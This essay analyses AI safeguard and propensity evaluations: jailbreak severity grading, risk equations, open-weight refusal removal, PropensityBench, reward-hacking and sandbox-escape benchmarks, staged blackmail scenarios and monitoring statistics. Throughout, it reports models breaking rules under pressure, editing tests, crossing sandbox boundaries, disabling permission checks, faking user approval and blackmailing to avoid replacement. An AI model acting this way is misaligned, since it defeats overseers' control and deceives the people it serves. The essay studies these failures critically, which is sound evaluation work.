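Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the jailbroken model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. The earlier statement had not mentioned this. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

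If those results are right, the Amazon researchers got nothing out of Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. This is good evidence that this output was not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might also have worked on harder problems that only Fable 5 could solve. Trying it on vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find would test this. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but doesn't describe such a test.

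The government's side is harder to assess. Anthropic says that the order gave no details of the concern, and that it had received only verbal evidence before the suspension. But Anthropic had an interest in getting its models back into use. A government official who saw a new model's safeguards fail within three days might reasonably have wanted time to find out how far the failure went, even if the first example was harmless.

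The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures coverage of one known attack and doesn't show how the filter would do against a variation designed to avoid it. The filter also caused more false blocks during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

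### Grading a jailbreak

The trouble arose partly because Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before.

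The grade depends on four things:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

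Assessors score each factor and add the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, for instance because no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. By this reasoning, the Amazon finding would also score at or near zero if Anthropic's account of what other models can do is correct.

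Measuring harm against what attackers already have makes sense, since help they could get elsewhere doesn't make them more dangerous. But it means that if one developer releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in better-protected models becomes less severe on the scale. All of these models still need protecting, because an attacker can switch between them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's own account of its tests, argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others.

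Anthropic also has a stake in the scale, which it proposed after arguing in a dispute that a jailbreak was minor. Someone other than the developer should probably do the scoring, even if the four criteria are sound.

### From attacker effort to risk

A severity grade describes a jailbreak that someone has already found. Before release, a developer needs to estimate how much risk remains, given that people may eventually find jailbreaks. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says developers need a way to connect test results to risk, so that they can set a threshold and know when they have crossed it.

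Clymer and colleagues show how this could work in an example *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They consider a novice attacker who has less than $30,000 and spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write requests that such a person would need to make, and a red team tries to get useful answers from the protected model. For each red team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent.

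The red team should be at least as skilled and well resourced as the novices it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues also want the developer to pay red team members for breaking the safeguards and make sure they own no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer the release to go ahead.

Account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. Members of the main team keep their accounts, but the developer adds that time to their total whenever they would have been banned.

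The developer then estimates the expected damage per year:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards work by changing p(t). Suppose a person makes Q requests a day with an unprotected model and needs r requests to reach a given chance of success, which takes r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, the person reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days, and more people will have given up by then.

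In a simplified example with invented numbers, twenty people a year attempt a harmful project, and one in ten of those who persist to the end succeeds.

| | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 1% | 0.02 |
| Unprotected model | 50 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Model with safeguards | 100 | 5% | 0.10 |

Without safeguards, the model adds 0.58 successes per year. With them, it adds 0.08, so the safeguards remove about 86% of the added risk. The risk falls because getting the answers takes so long that most people give up, although a determined person can still get every answer.

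The result depends heavily on guesses. If 15% of people, rather than 5%, would persist for 100 days, the protected model adds 0.28 successes per year, 3.5 times as many. No attack test can measure how long would-be mass murderers are willing to work, so experts have to estimate this number. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that choosing cautious values for every parameter could produce false alarms.

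The calculation also assumes that time is the only obstacle, but an attacker might buy a jailbreak that somebody else has found. In the example, the developer therefore offers rewards for jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

A universal jailbreak could make E(r) fall sharply and suddenly. In the example, the red team therefore keeps testing after release, and the developer commits to improving the safeguards or restricting access within a month of finding that the risk is heading above the threshold. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed time to finish their projects, so a response within a month would be quick enough. That would be far too slow for a harm that takes a few days or a handful of requests, and Clymer and colleagues don't solve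 this problem.

### Models that anyone can download

This argument depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model* and run them on their own computers. The developer then can't ban users, monitor conversations or require a filter, and can't take the model back if someone finds a jailbreak. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a user can remove them with a little fine-tuning.

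In the safety case's terms, E(r) stops growing with the number of requests. Someone attacking a protected service may have to get past the filter for each request, but someone with the weights only has to remove the refusals once. They can also share the modified copy, so others don't have to remove the refusals themselves.

Break rates for the unmodified model are therefore a poor measure of what such an attacker can get. The open-weight model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the 11.4% break rate in Gray Swan's contest. That figure is useful to a company that runs the model for its own customers, who can't change the weights. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, told reporters that such a company would want reasonable behaviour built in by default. But if Nvidia halved the break rate, someone who had downloaded the model and removed its refusals would be just as dangerous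 as before.

A safeguard evaluation for an open-weight model has to let the attacker change the weights. The tester removes the refusals, trains the model further on relevant material, and measures what it can then do. The tester should have as much computing power and data as the attacker in the threat model. For most harms, this is almost the same as a capability evaluation, because the modified model gives whatever help it can.

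One kind of protection that could still work after someone downloads a model is keeping dangerous knowledge out of it. A developer can try to do this by leaving the knowledge out of the training data or by removing it afterwards, which researchers call *unlearning*. Clymer and colleagues note that it is unclear how well leaving it out works, partly because much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses, and that researchers have got round current unlearning methods. Testing either approach means trying to put the knowledge back and comparing the effort required with that of learning it some other way.

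Other defences work outside the model. For example, if software companies use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do, successful misuse becomes less likely or less damaging. In the safety case's equation, this lowers p(t) or D without changing E(r), so it can help even when the model has no working safeguards.

A test of an open-weight model also has to allow for attack techniques that people will invent after the release, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. A developer that runs its model as a service can release it with safeguards good enough for current attacks and improve them later.

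## Building situations in which a model might do harm unprompted

In a propensity evaluation, nobody asks the model to do harm, so the tester must either wait for it to do so or build a situation in which it might. Waiting can take a long time: Anthropic's monitoring caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, so someone reading completions at random would have to read more than 10,000, on average, to find one case. A built situation can produce cases much faster, but the tester's design may then be part of what caused the behaviour.

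### Degrees of prompting

"Unprompted" means that nobody asked for the harmful act. It can't mean that nothing led up to it, because a model acts only when it has some text to respond to. Testers usually add something that makes harm more likely. Suppose an agent's job is to update a company's printers:

| What the tester adds | Example | What a harmful act would then suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Update the printers." | the agent does harm in routine work |
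| An assigned goal | "Keep costs as low as you can." | it puts the goal ahead of rules nobody repeated |
| A tempting shortcut | an administrator's password is in an open file | it takes a dubious route when that is easier |
| An obstacle | the update tool keeps failing | it works round a block instead of reporting it |
| Pressure | a manager writes that the job must finish today | it gives way when someone pushes |
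| A conflict of aims | emails show that the company will replace the agent | it puts its own aims ahead of the company's |

Each addition to the scenario narrows the claim that a harmful result can support. If the agent copies private files during a routine update, it could do the same in any job. If it does so only after a manager has written six times that the company is about to collapse, the tester has learned how the agent behaves under that kind of pressure. That is weak evidence of how it would behave with a patient manager.

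A feature added to a test situation, such as a broken tool or a goal, can also suggest an innocent explanation for what the model does. An agent that works round a broken tool may have thought it had permission, and an agent with a goal may have taken the goal too literally. *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, with instructions to maximise profit. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter article on the two models' system cards, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 lied and fixed prices in the simulation. It also promised a customer a refund and then debated whether to pay the $3.50, because "every dollar counts". The model wasn't told to cheat anyone, but profit was its only assigned goal, so the result is better evidence of what it will do for such a goal than of how honest it is in general.

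If a test puts enough pressure on a model, any harm the model does is no longer unprompted. An instruction to succeed "at any cost", for example, comes close to a request for harm. One way to draw the line is to ask whether a sensible new employee would read the message as permission to cause harm. If so, the test is closer to a safeguard evaluation, because it measures whether the model refuses a bad instruction.

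### The parts of a scenario

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent will destroy records it has been told to keep. The tester needs an *ordinary task*, such as freeing up space on a file server, and an *opportunity for harm*, such as a large folder of financial records with a notice that the company must keep them. The tester should also include a *harmless alternative*, such as compressing some old videos, which takes longer. Without an alternative, the agent can avoid harm only by abandoning the task, and the test then measures how willing it is to give up.

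The tester also needs to write a precise definition of the harmful act before the first run, such as "deletes any file in the records folder after opening the notice". This excludes an agent that deletes files without opening the notice, which was careless but didn't break a rule it knew about. The tester must also decide whether to count failed attempts, and cases where the agent considers deleting the records in its reasoning but doesn't do it. A broader definition gives a higher rate from the same transcripts.

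Finally, a *control version* removes the temptation and leaves everything else the same. In this case, the server could contain plenty of junk that the agent can delete quickly, so that it gains nothing by touching the records. If it deletes them just as often in the control, it isn't giving in to temptation. It may have misunderstood the notice, or it may delete large folders without looking. (One control is rarely enough to separate all the possible causes.)

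### A safe tool that never works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) contains 979 such scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and *self-proliferation*, which covers behaviour such as a model copying itself or acquiring resources. In each scenario, an agent has a task and can finish it with either a safe tool or a harmful one. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. Both tools are simulated, so the agent can choose the harmful one without any real skill in, say, chemistry.

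The safe tool always returns an error. The agent is told that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so trying to fix it is pointless. After 12 turns, or sooner if the agent gives up, a message arrives that adds pressure. Each of the 12 messages is more intense than the last, and the senders rise from automated systems to senior executives. Each series of messages uses one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, financial losses or a threat to replace the agent. A run counts as a failure if the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point.

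Sehwag and colleagues tested 12 models, all now old. In one condition, they also gave the forbidden tool a bland name but kept its function and the warning about it the same. For example, they changed "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode".

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, bland name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
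| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, they answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rule can't explain much of the 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The large effect of the name suggests that some models reacted more to alarming words than to the consequences, which the warning described in both conditions.

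The scores are harder to interpret as rates of harm. Even the "no pressure" column includes an obstacle, because the safe tool fails from the start. The agent's only harmless option is to give up, and when it does, the test continues with a stronger message if one is left. GPT-4o gave up at 52% of the pressure levels.

This repetition could raise the scores even if the content of the messages had no effect. There are 13 stages, counting the one without pressure. If GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool at every stage, and the stages were independent, it would use the tool at some point in this share of scenarios:

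1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ ≈ 46.5%

Its actual score was 46.1%, so asking again might alone account for the whole increase. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation predicts 39%, about half of the actual 77.8%, so the pressure itself probably mattered. This check is rough because the model can see everything that happened at earlier stages. A control with 12 neutral reminders would be a better test.

The design also doesn't separate propensity from ability as cleanly as Sehwag and colleagues intend. An agent has to gather information before it can call the safe tool, but the forbidden tool needs no inputs. A weak model might call the forbidden tool partly because it is easier to use. The researchers do measure how competently each model uses the tools, and they find almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's general ability and its score.

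### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Other evaluations give the model a job with a shortcut in it, rather than an emergency. Taking the shortcut, known as reward hacking, can distort a capability score, but it can also be misconduct. A customer who asks an agent for payment software that passes a set of tests wants software that works. If the agent edits the tests until they pass, the customer may not find out until payments fail.

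Models can learn to reward hack during training. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers using reinforcement learning have to design training tasks carefully, or models may settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured cheating by giving agents programming problems in an environment where it was easy to cheat. An agent could edit the test files or write a program that just stored the expected answers. The researchers tried three ways of catching this: running the program on tests the agent hadn't seen, having a language model judge the work, and checking whether the test files had changed.

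The three methods in effect define the harmful act differently. A program may fail unseen tests because of an honest mistake, and a check for edited files misses a program that stores the answers. When Gabor and colleagues compared the methods with human review, the model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the unseen tests added little.

Some shortcuts are also worse than others. For *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) built multi-step tasks in which an agent could skip a verification step, infer the answer from information stored near the task, or tamper with the functions that check its work. Inferring an answer from a file name might just be clever if nobody has forbidden it. Tampering with the checks is much worse because it also disables the means of detecting the shortcut. Across 13 models, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports shortcut rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet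 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. A single rate per model doesn't show whether the model mostly took the clever shortcuts or the destructive ones.

Gray Swan runs a similar test on newer models, using 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat to complete an ordinary task. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged across the scenarios. Among the models Gray Swan reported on in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. The company keeps the scenarios private, so developers can't easily train a model specifically to behave well in them.

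An average over 25 scenarios can hide very different patterns. Astra's average cheating rate of 0.8% could mean that it cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or that it cheats occasionally in all of them. In the first case, the cheating is a serious problem for a customer whose work resembles that one scenario and almost no problem for everyone else. Hydrogen must have cheated in at least five scenarios to average 18.6%, because each scenario can contribute at most 4 percentage points.

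These tests prompt the agent less than PropensityBench does, so they support a broader claim. No manager threatens the agent, and shortcuts like these turn up in real programming work. But the tester chose tasks with a shortcut, and the share of real tasks that have one is unknown. Hydrogen's score therefore doesn't mean that it cheats on 18.6% of users' tasks.

### A sandbox with holes in it

Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test combines an obstacle with a shortcut: in most of its more than 1,800 scenarios, the agent can finish the task only by taking a way out that it shouldn't. Help Net Security reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

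| Model | Scenarios in which it crossed the boundary |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The harmful act is easy to define here because a program can check whether the agent touched anything outside the boundary. How bad the act is depends on the instructions. Using an outside password is a clear breach if the agent was told to stay inside, but could be an honest mistake if nobody mentioned the boundary.

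Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary less than a sixth as often as Mythos 5.1. This is unlikely to be because it couldn't find the way out, since it is better than Mythos 5.1 at finding security flaws and Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, and this suspicion could have made it more careful. But Opus 5.5 said so less often and scored almost the same, so suspicion probably isn't the whole explanation.

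Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% still means it crossed the boundary in at least 55 scenarios. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox, so this rate is roughly how often the model breaks out when the honest course is to report failure. A second set of scenarios, with tasks that can be solved inside the sandbox, would show how often it breaks out when it doesn't need to.

### Letting a model improvise the situations

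A fixed set of scenarios misses harms that its designers didn't imagine. In an *automated behavioural audit*, a language model called the *auditor* invents much of the scenario, plays the user, and can make up what the tested model's tools return. It also adapts to the conversation. For example, if the tested model hesitates to send a customer's data to a stranger, the auditor might have the stranger claim to be from the legal department. A judge then scores the transcript for various kinds of bad behaviour.

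Audits are good at finding problems but less good at measuring how common they are. Each tested model gets a somewhat different conversation, and the auditor is looking for bad behaviour, so the situations aren't a fair sample of ordinary use. If the auditor becomes more skilful between two releases, the newer model could get a worse score even if it behaves the same as the older one.

The overall score can also combine behaviours that a propensity evaluation should separate. Anthropic said the misaligned behaviour it measured in its assessment of Mythos 5 included both the model's own actions, such as deception, and its cooperation with a user's misuse. Cooperation with misuse is a safeguard problem because the user asked for the harm.

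A model can score worse on overall misaligned behaviour without doing more harm unprompted. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports that the model did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, though better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It went along with misuse and unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Anthropic also reports on narrower categories, including misleading users and concerning behaviour at the model's own initiative. The last is closest to propensity as defined here.

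Audits can miss harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges, among other limitations, that some *context-dependent misalignment*, meaning bad behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances, may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their propensities might change suddenly as they get larger.

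Behaviour with a rare trigger is particularly hard to find. If a model misbehaves in one situation out of 10,000 and the auditor stages 2,000 situations at random, there is an 82% chance that none of them will trigger the behaviour. A good auditor does better than random by concentrating on suspicious areas, but only if the trigger is something the auditor would think of. An auditor from the same family as the tested model may well overlook the same things.

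Other evidence can fill some of the gaps. Monitoring of Mythos 5.1's internal use caught very rare cases in which the model launched *subagents*, helper copies that take on part of a task, with permission checks disabled. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files beyond its environment, which Anthropic rated low in severity. Both happened while the model was working, in settings that no auditor had improvised.

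### Is the model only playing along?

The most dramatic results come from scenarios least like everyday work. In its 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic placed models in a simulated company where they could read and send emails. In the best-known scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he dropped the plan. Nobody had asked them to blackmail him, but the scenario included conflicting goals, pressure and an obvious means of blackmail.

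Sceptics object that such a scene measures role-play or suggestibility rather than a tendency to do harm. The affair has no bearing on the model's office work, and a model trained on many thrillers could guess why it was included. The model may be role-playing, treating the emails as fiction and continuing the story, or it may be suggestible and simply take the option that the scene keeps pointing to.

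*Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's Coding Legacy*, a newsletter article, quotes Anthropic's suggestion in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that previous models may have recognised the tests as fictional and merely "played along". Those models often acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then decided that their goals justified it. Sonnet 4.5 essentially never acted deceptively in its own interest in any of the settings Anthropic tested, but it sometimes remarked that a scene looked like a test, and it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Recognising a test might therefore make one model behave worse and another behave better, so testers can't assume that the rate of harmful behaviour is lower outside tests.

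The PropensityBench results count against one version of the role-play explanation. If the models had been playing a villain, a sinister name should have made the forbidden tool more attractive, but the average rate of using it rose from 46.9% to 64.2% when the name was bland. Suggestibility fits this result better, since a bland name makes the tool seem acceptable. Test recognition also fits better, since a tool with "force" in its name may reveal that the scenario is a test. The models' statements that the tool was forbidden don't help to decide between these explanations, because a model playing a villain could also know it was forbidden.

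A model's actions can have real effects even if it thinks it is in a story. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Suggestibility is also a safety problem in itself. Real managers exaggerate, set impossible deadlines and write again when they get no answer. An agent that breaks an explicit rule under pressure from a dozen such emails is unsafe to use in their offices.

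The objection does hold against two stronger claims. Blackmail in a staged scene doesn't show that a model wants to survive, because a model that was only following the plot would write the same emails. The blackmail rate also can't be used to estimate how often models would blackmail people in real companies, where few agents will encounter a threat, a secret and a deadline at once. The scene can show that a model will write a blackmail threat under some conditions, which is a reason to test for it under milder ones.

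The objection that a model may be role-playing applies less to tests built around everyday work. A programming task with an editable test file has no villain or plot, so role-play is a much less plausible explanation for Gemini 4 Hydrogen's 18.6% result than for blackmail.

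## Estimating how often, and why, models do harm unprompted

A transcript of a model writing a blackmail threat shows that this can happen, but not how often it would or which part of the scenario caused it. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI complained that research on "scheming" (an AI's covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend) relied too heavily on such transcripts. They compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

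### The trouble with anecdotes

A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which became famous as evidence that apes could combine words. Nobody had worked out how often such a combination would occur by chance. Later the psychologist Herbert Terrace documented every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

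Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on AI. In one much-repeated story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

Many studies also had no control condition. They compared a model's behaviour with perfect behaviour, but a model that makes random mistakes would also fall short of that standard. One study of models cheating at chess included unexpected moves in its definition of a "hack" because they might have been attempts to confuse the opponent, though they might also have been ordinary bad moves.

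Summerfield and colleagues also think a menacing cover story can make an ordinary result look sinister. Suppose a model is told to finish some maths problems and also to shut down halfway, and it sometimes carries on. A model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might be just as inconsistent, and nobody would be alarmed. This is a good reason to run the dessert version as a control. The shutdown result is still a concern, though, because an operator whose agent won't reliably stop has a problem whatever the cause.

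The critique applies even when the worst case is catastrophic. A single example justifies a larger test, but it can't show how large the risk is.

### Twelve factors, varied independently

In a later UK AISI study, *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tried to meet these objections. They built 11 test environments from six basic scenarios. In one, an AI picks out important Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, a user asks the AI to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the AI can fail to send it. The researchers call such acts "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because many have innocent explanations.

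They then varied 12 features of the environments. Six were *strategic*, meaning that they affected whether misconduct would help the AI pursue a goal:

- whether the AI had a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted
- whether the AI faced replacement or some other threat
- whether a person would review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything
- whether the AI's written reasoning was supposedly private

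The other six were instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions either to act independently or to consult people, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag in which the AI wrote its reasoning.

For each run, the researchers chose each factor's value at random, independently of the others. This helps to separate explanations that a single scene can't distinguish. If a model suppresses the message about its own discontinuation, it may be protecting itself, or the scene may be so contrived that the model would do almost anything the scene hinted at. If it suppresses messages just as often when it faces no threat, self-protection is a poor explanation.

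The study covered 23 models and 628,653 runs. A judge model flagged unsanctioned behaviour in 132,669 of the runs, or 21%. The researchers' first environments typically produced no misconduct, so they adjusted the environments until some appeared. They also gave more runs to the conditions they expected to cause it. The 21% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often models misbehave in real use.

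### From odds to rates

To separate the effects of the factors, Järviniemi and colleagues used *logistic regression*:

P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂))

Here b is the baseline for a model in an environment, and each c depends on the value of one factor. The *odds* of an event are P / (1 − P), which here equal e^(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂). Changing one factor therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, called the *odds ratio*.

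Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, and adding a goal conflict has an odds ratio of 2. The odds start at 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 and double to 0.222. The new rate is 0.222 / 1.222, or about 18%. The same odds ratio has a different effect on the rate at each starting point:

| Starting rate | Rate after an odds ratio of 2 | Rate after an odds ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 52.6% |
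| 50% | 66.7% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 98.9% |

Odds ratios are useful here because the starting rates vary so much. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first makes misconduct five times as common. The odds ratios are about 5.2 and 1.2.

The equation assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other factors, so it would miss, for example, a threat that matters only when the agent also has a goal to protect. In a check on selected models and environments, the 12 factors often explained much less of the behaviour than a version that included details specific to each environment.

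### What changed the models' behaviour

Goal instructions, goal conflicts, instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence had the largest effects. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a separate regression for each model in each environment. Of the statistically significant effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts in these regressions, 92% were in the expected direction, raising the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. This consistency suggests a general tendency rather than a quirk of one environment. Threats and supposedly private reasoning had less consistent effects.

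Strategic and non-strategic factors mattered about equally. The researchers measured how much each group improved the regression's predictions. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic ones alone by 50, and both together by 100. The strategic factors contribute 60 units when added first and 50 when added second. The average is 55, so their share is 55%. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the strategic share was between 30% and 70%.

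The "about half" figure is hard to interpret, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on which factors they chose and how strongly they emphasized each one. A goal conflict could take up several paragraphs of company messages, whereas the signs that an act would be useless were often subtle.

If a model suppresses a message to save itself, it should do so less often when doing so can't save it. But whether suppression would work had little effect on how often the models did it. This is some evidence that they were responding more to the drama of the situation than to the consequences, unless they missed the subtle signs that the act was useless.

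The study found no clear link between how capable models were and how strategically they behaved, but more capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict. This was especially true of the Claude 4.5 models in the chip-purchase scenario. These models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but often asked the user for clarification instead when there was one. The study counted this as unsanctioned because the email was urgent, though some employers would prefer an assistant that asks.

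### Circular analysis

Adjusting a scene until misconduct appears can ruin an experiment about what causes it. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scene in which the company threatens to replace the model, and runs each version 20 times. If the true rate of misconduct is 5% in every version, there is still a 79% chance that at least one version produces three or more harmful runs, an apparent rate of at least 15%.

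The tester picks that version, removes the threat and runs it again. The rate will probably fall back towards 5%, even if the threat had no effect, because the tester chose the version for its unusually high score. This is *regression to the mean*. A tester who concludes from the drop that the model was trying to preserve itself has made the mistake that Järviniemi and colleagues call *circular analysis*.

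Rerunning the chosen version with the threat still in place would expose this kind of luck. But the tester may also have found wording that does provoke misconduct, though only when combined with that particular threat. Almost any change to the scene could then lower the misconduct rate, whether or not the model was acting to avoid being replaced.

To reduce this bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, but they couldn't remove it entirely. Goal instructions were present in 89% of runs and goal conflicts in 75%, so the adjustments probably suited those conditions best, which could exaggerate the effects of both. A strong bias, though, should also have made the usefulness of the act look important, because the act could succeed in 85% of runs.

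None of this makes the test scenarios more like ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to real use, partly because the output of some models mentioned that the scenario might be a test.

### What zero events can rule out

A propensity test often finds nothing, and the number of trials determines how reassuring that is. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

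(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

In one of the *Propensity Inference* environments, a fake request from the US Department of Justice tempted the AI to leak information about an espionage operation. GPT-5.2 never leaked it in 2,172 runs, and neither did Claude Opus 4.5 in 400. The upper bounds on their true leak rates are about 0.14% and 0.75%. GPT-5.2's bound is lower because it had more than five times as many runs.

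For routine work, the tester can multiply the upper bound on the rate of harm by the number of interactions. According to AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI's monitoring system reviews tens of millions of interactions with its internal coding agents. If an agent does no harm in 3,000 routine test interactions, the upper bound is 0.1%, which allows up to 10,000 harmful interactions in ten million. Reducing that number to one would take 30 million test interactions without harm.

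The trials must also resemble the work the model does in deployment. Running ten tasks 300 times each gives 3,000 trials, but they can't detect a behaviour whose trigger isn't in those ten tasks. Multiplying the bound from the espionage scenario by the volume of ordinary traffic also makes no sense, because hardly any of that traffic involves espionage.

### Watching real use

Monitoring can cover far more interactions than a test. Anthropic reviewed its internal traffic, which includes both staff's ordinary use and test transcripts, and found the workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the 5.1 model's completions. The model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.001%. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model quoted an approval the user had never given. Another safeguard blocked several of the other attempts. Anthropic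 found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own in these cases.

The 0.01% figure is a share of completions, and one task can involve many completions. If a task took 200 completions and the events were spread evenly, a rate just under 0.01% per completion would affect nearly 2% of tasks.

A monitoring system that catches half of the cases would report only half the true rate, and nobody can use its alerts alone to calculate the share it misses. The 5.1 model's sandbox breach appeared in only one of an outside tester's thousands of trials. The tester then went back through older results and found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same evaluation, which apparently nobody had noticed until they knew what to look for.

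A ceiling is also too coarse for comparing models, because two models could both stay under it while one misbehaved ten times as often as the other. Anthropic gave the same figure, fewer than 0.01%, for Claude Opus 5, and described it as comparable to Mythos 5.

Monitoring can still find problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-release evaluations hadn't captured, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. But monitoring finds harm only after it has happened.

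### Forecasting rare behaviour

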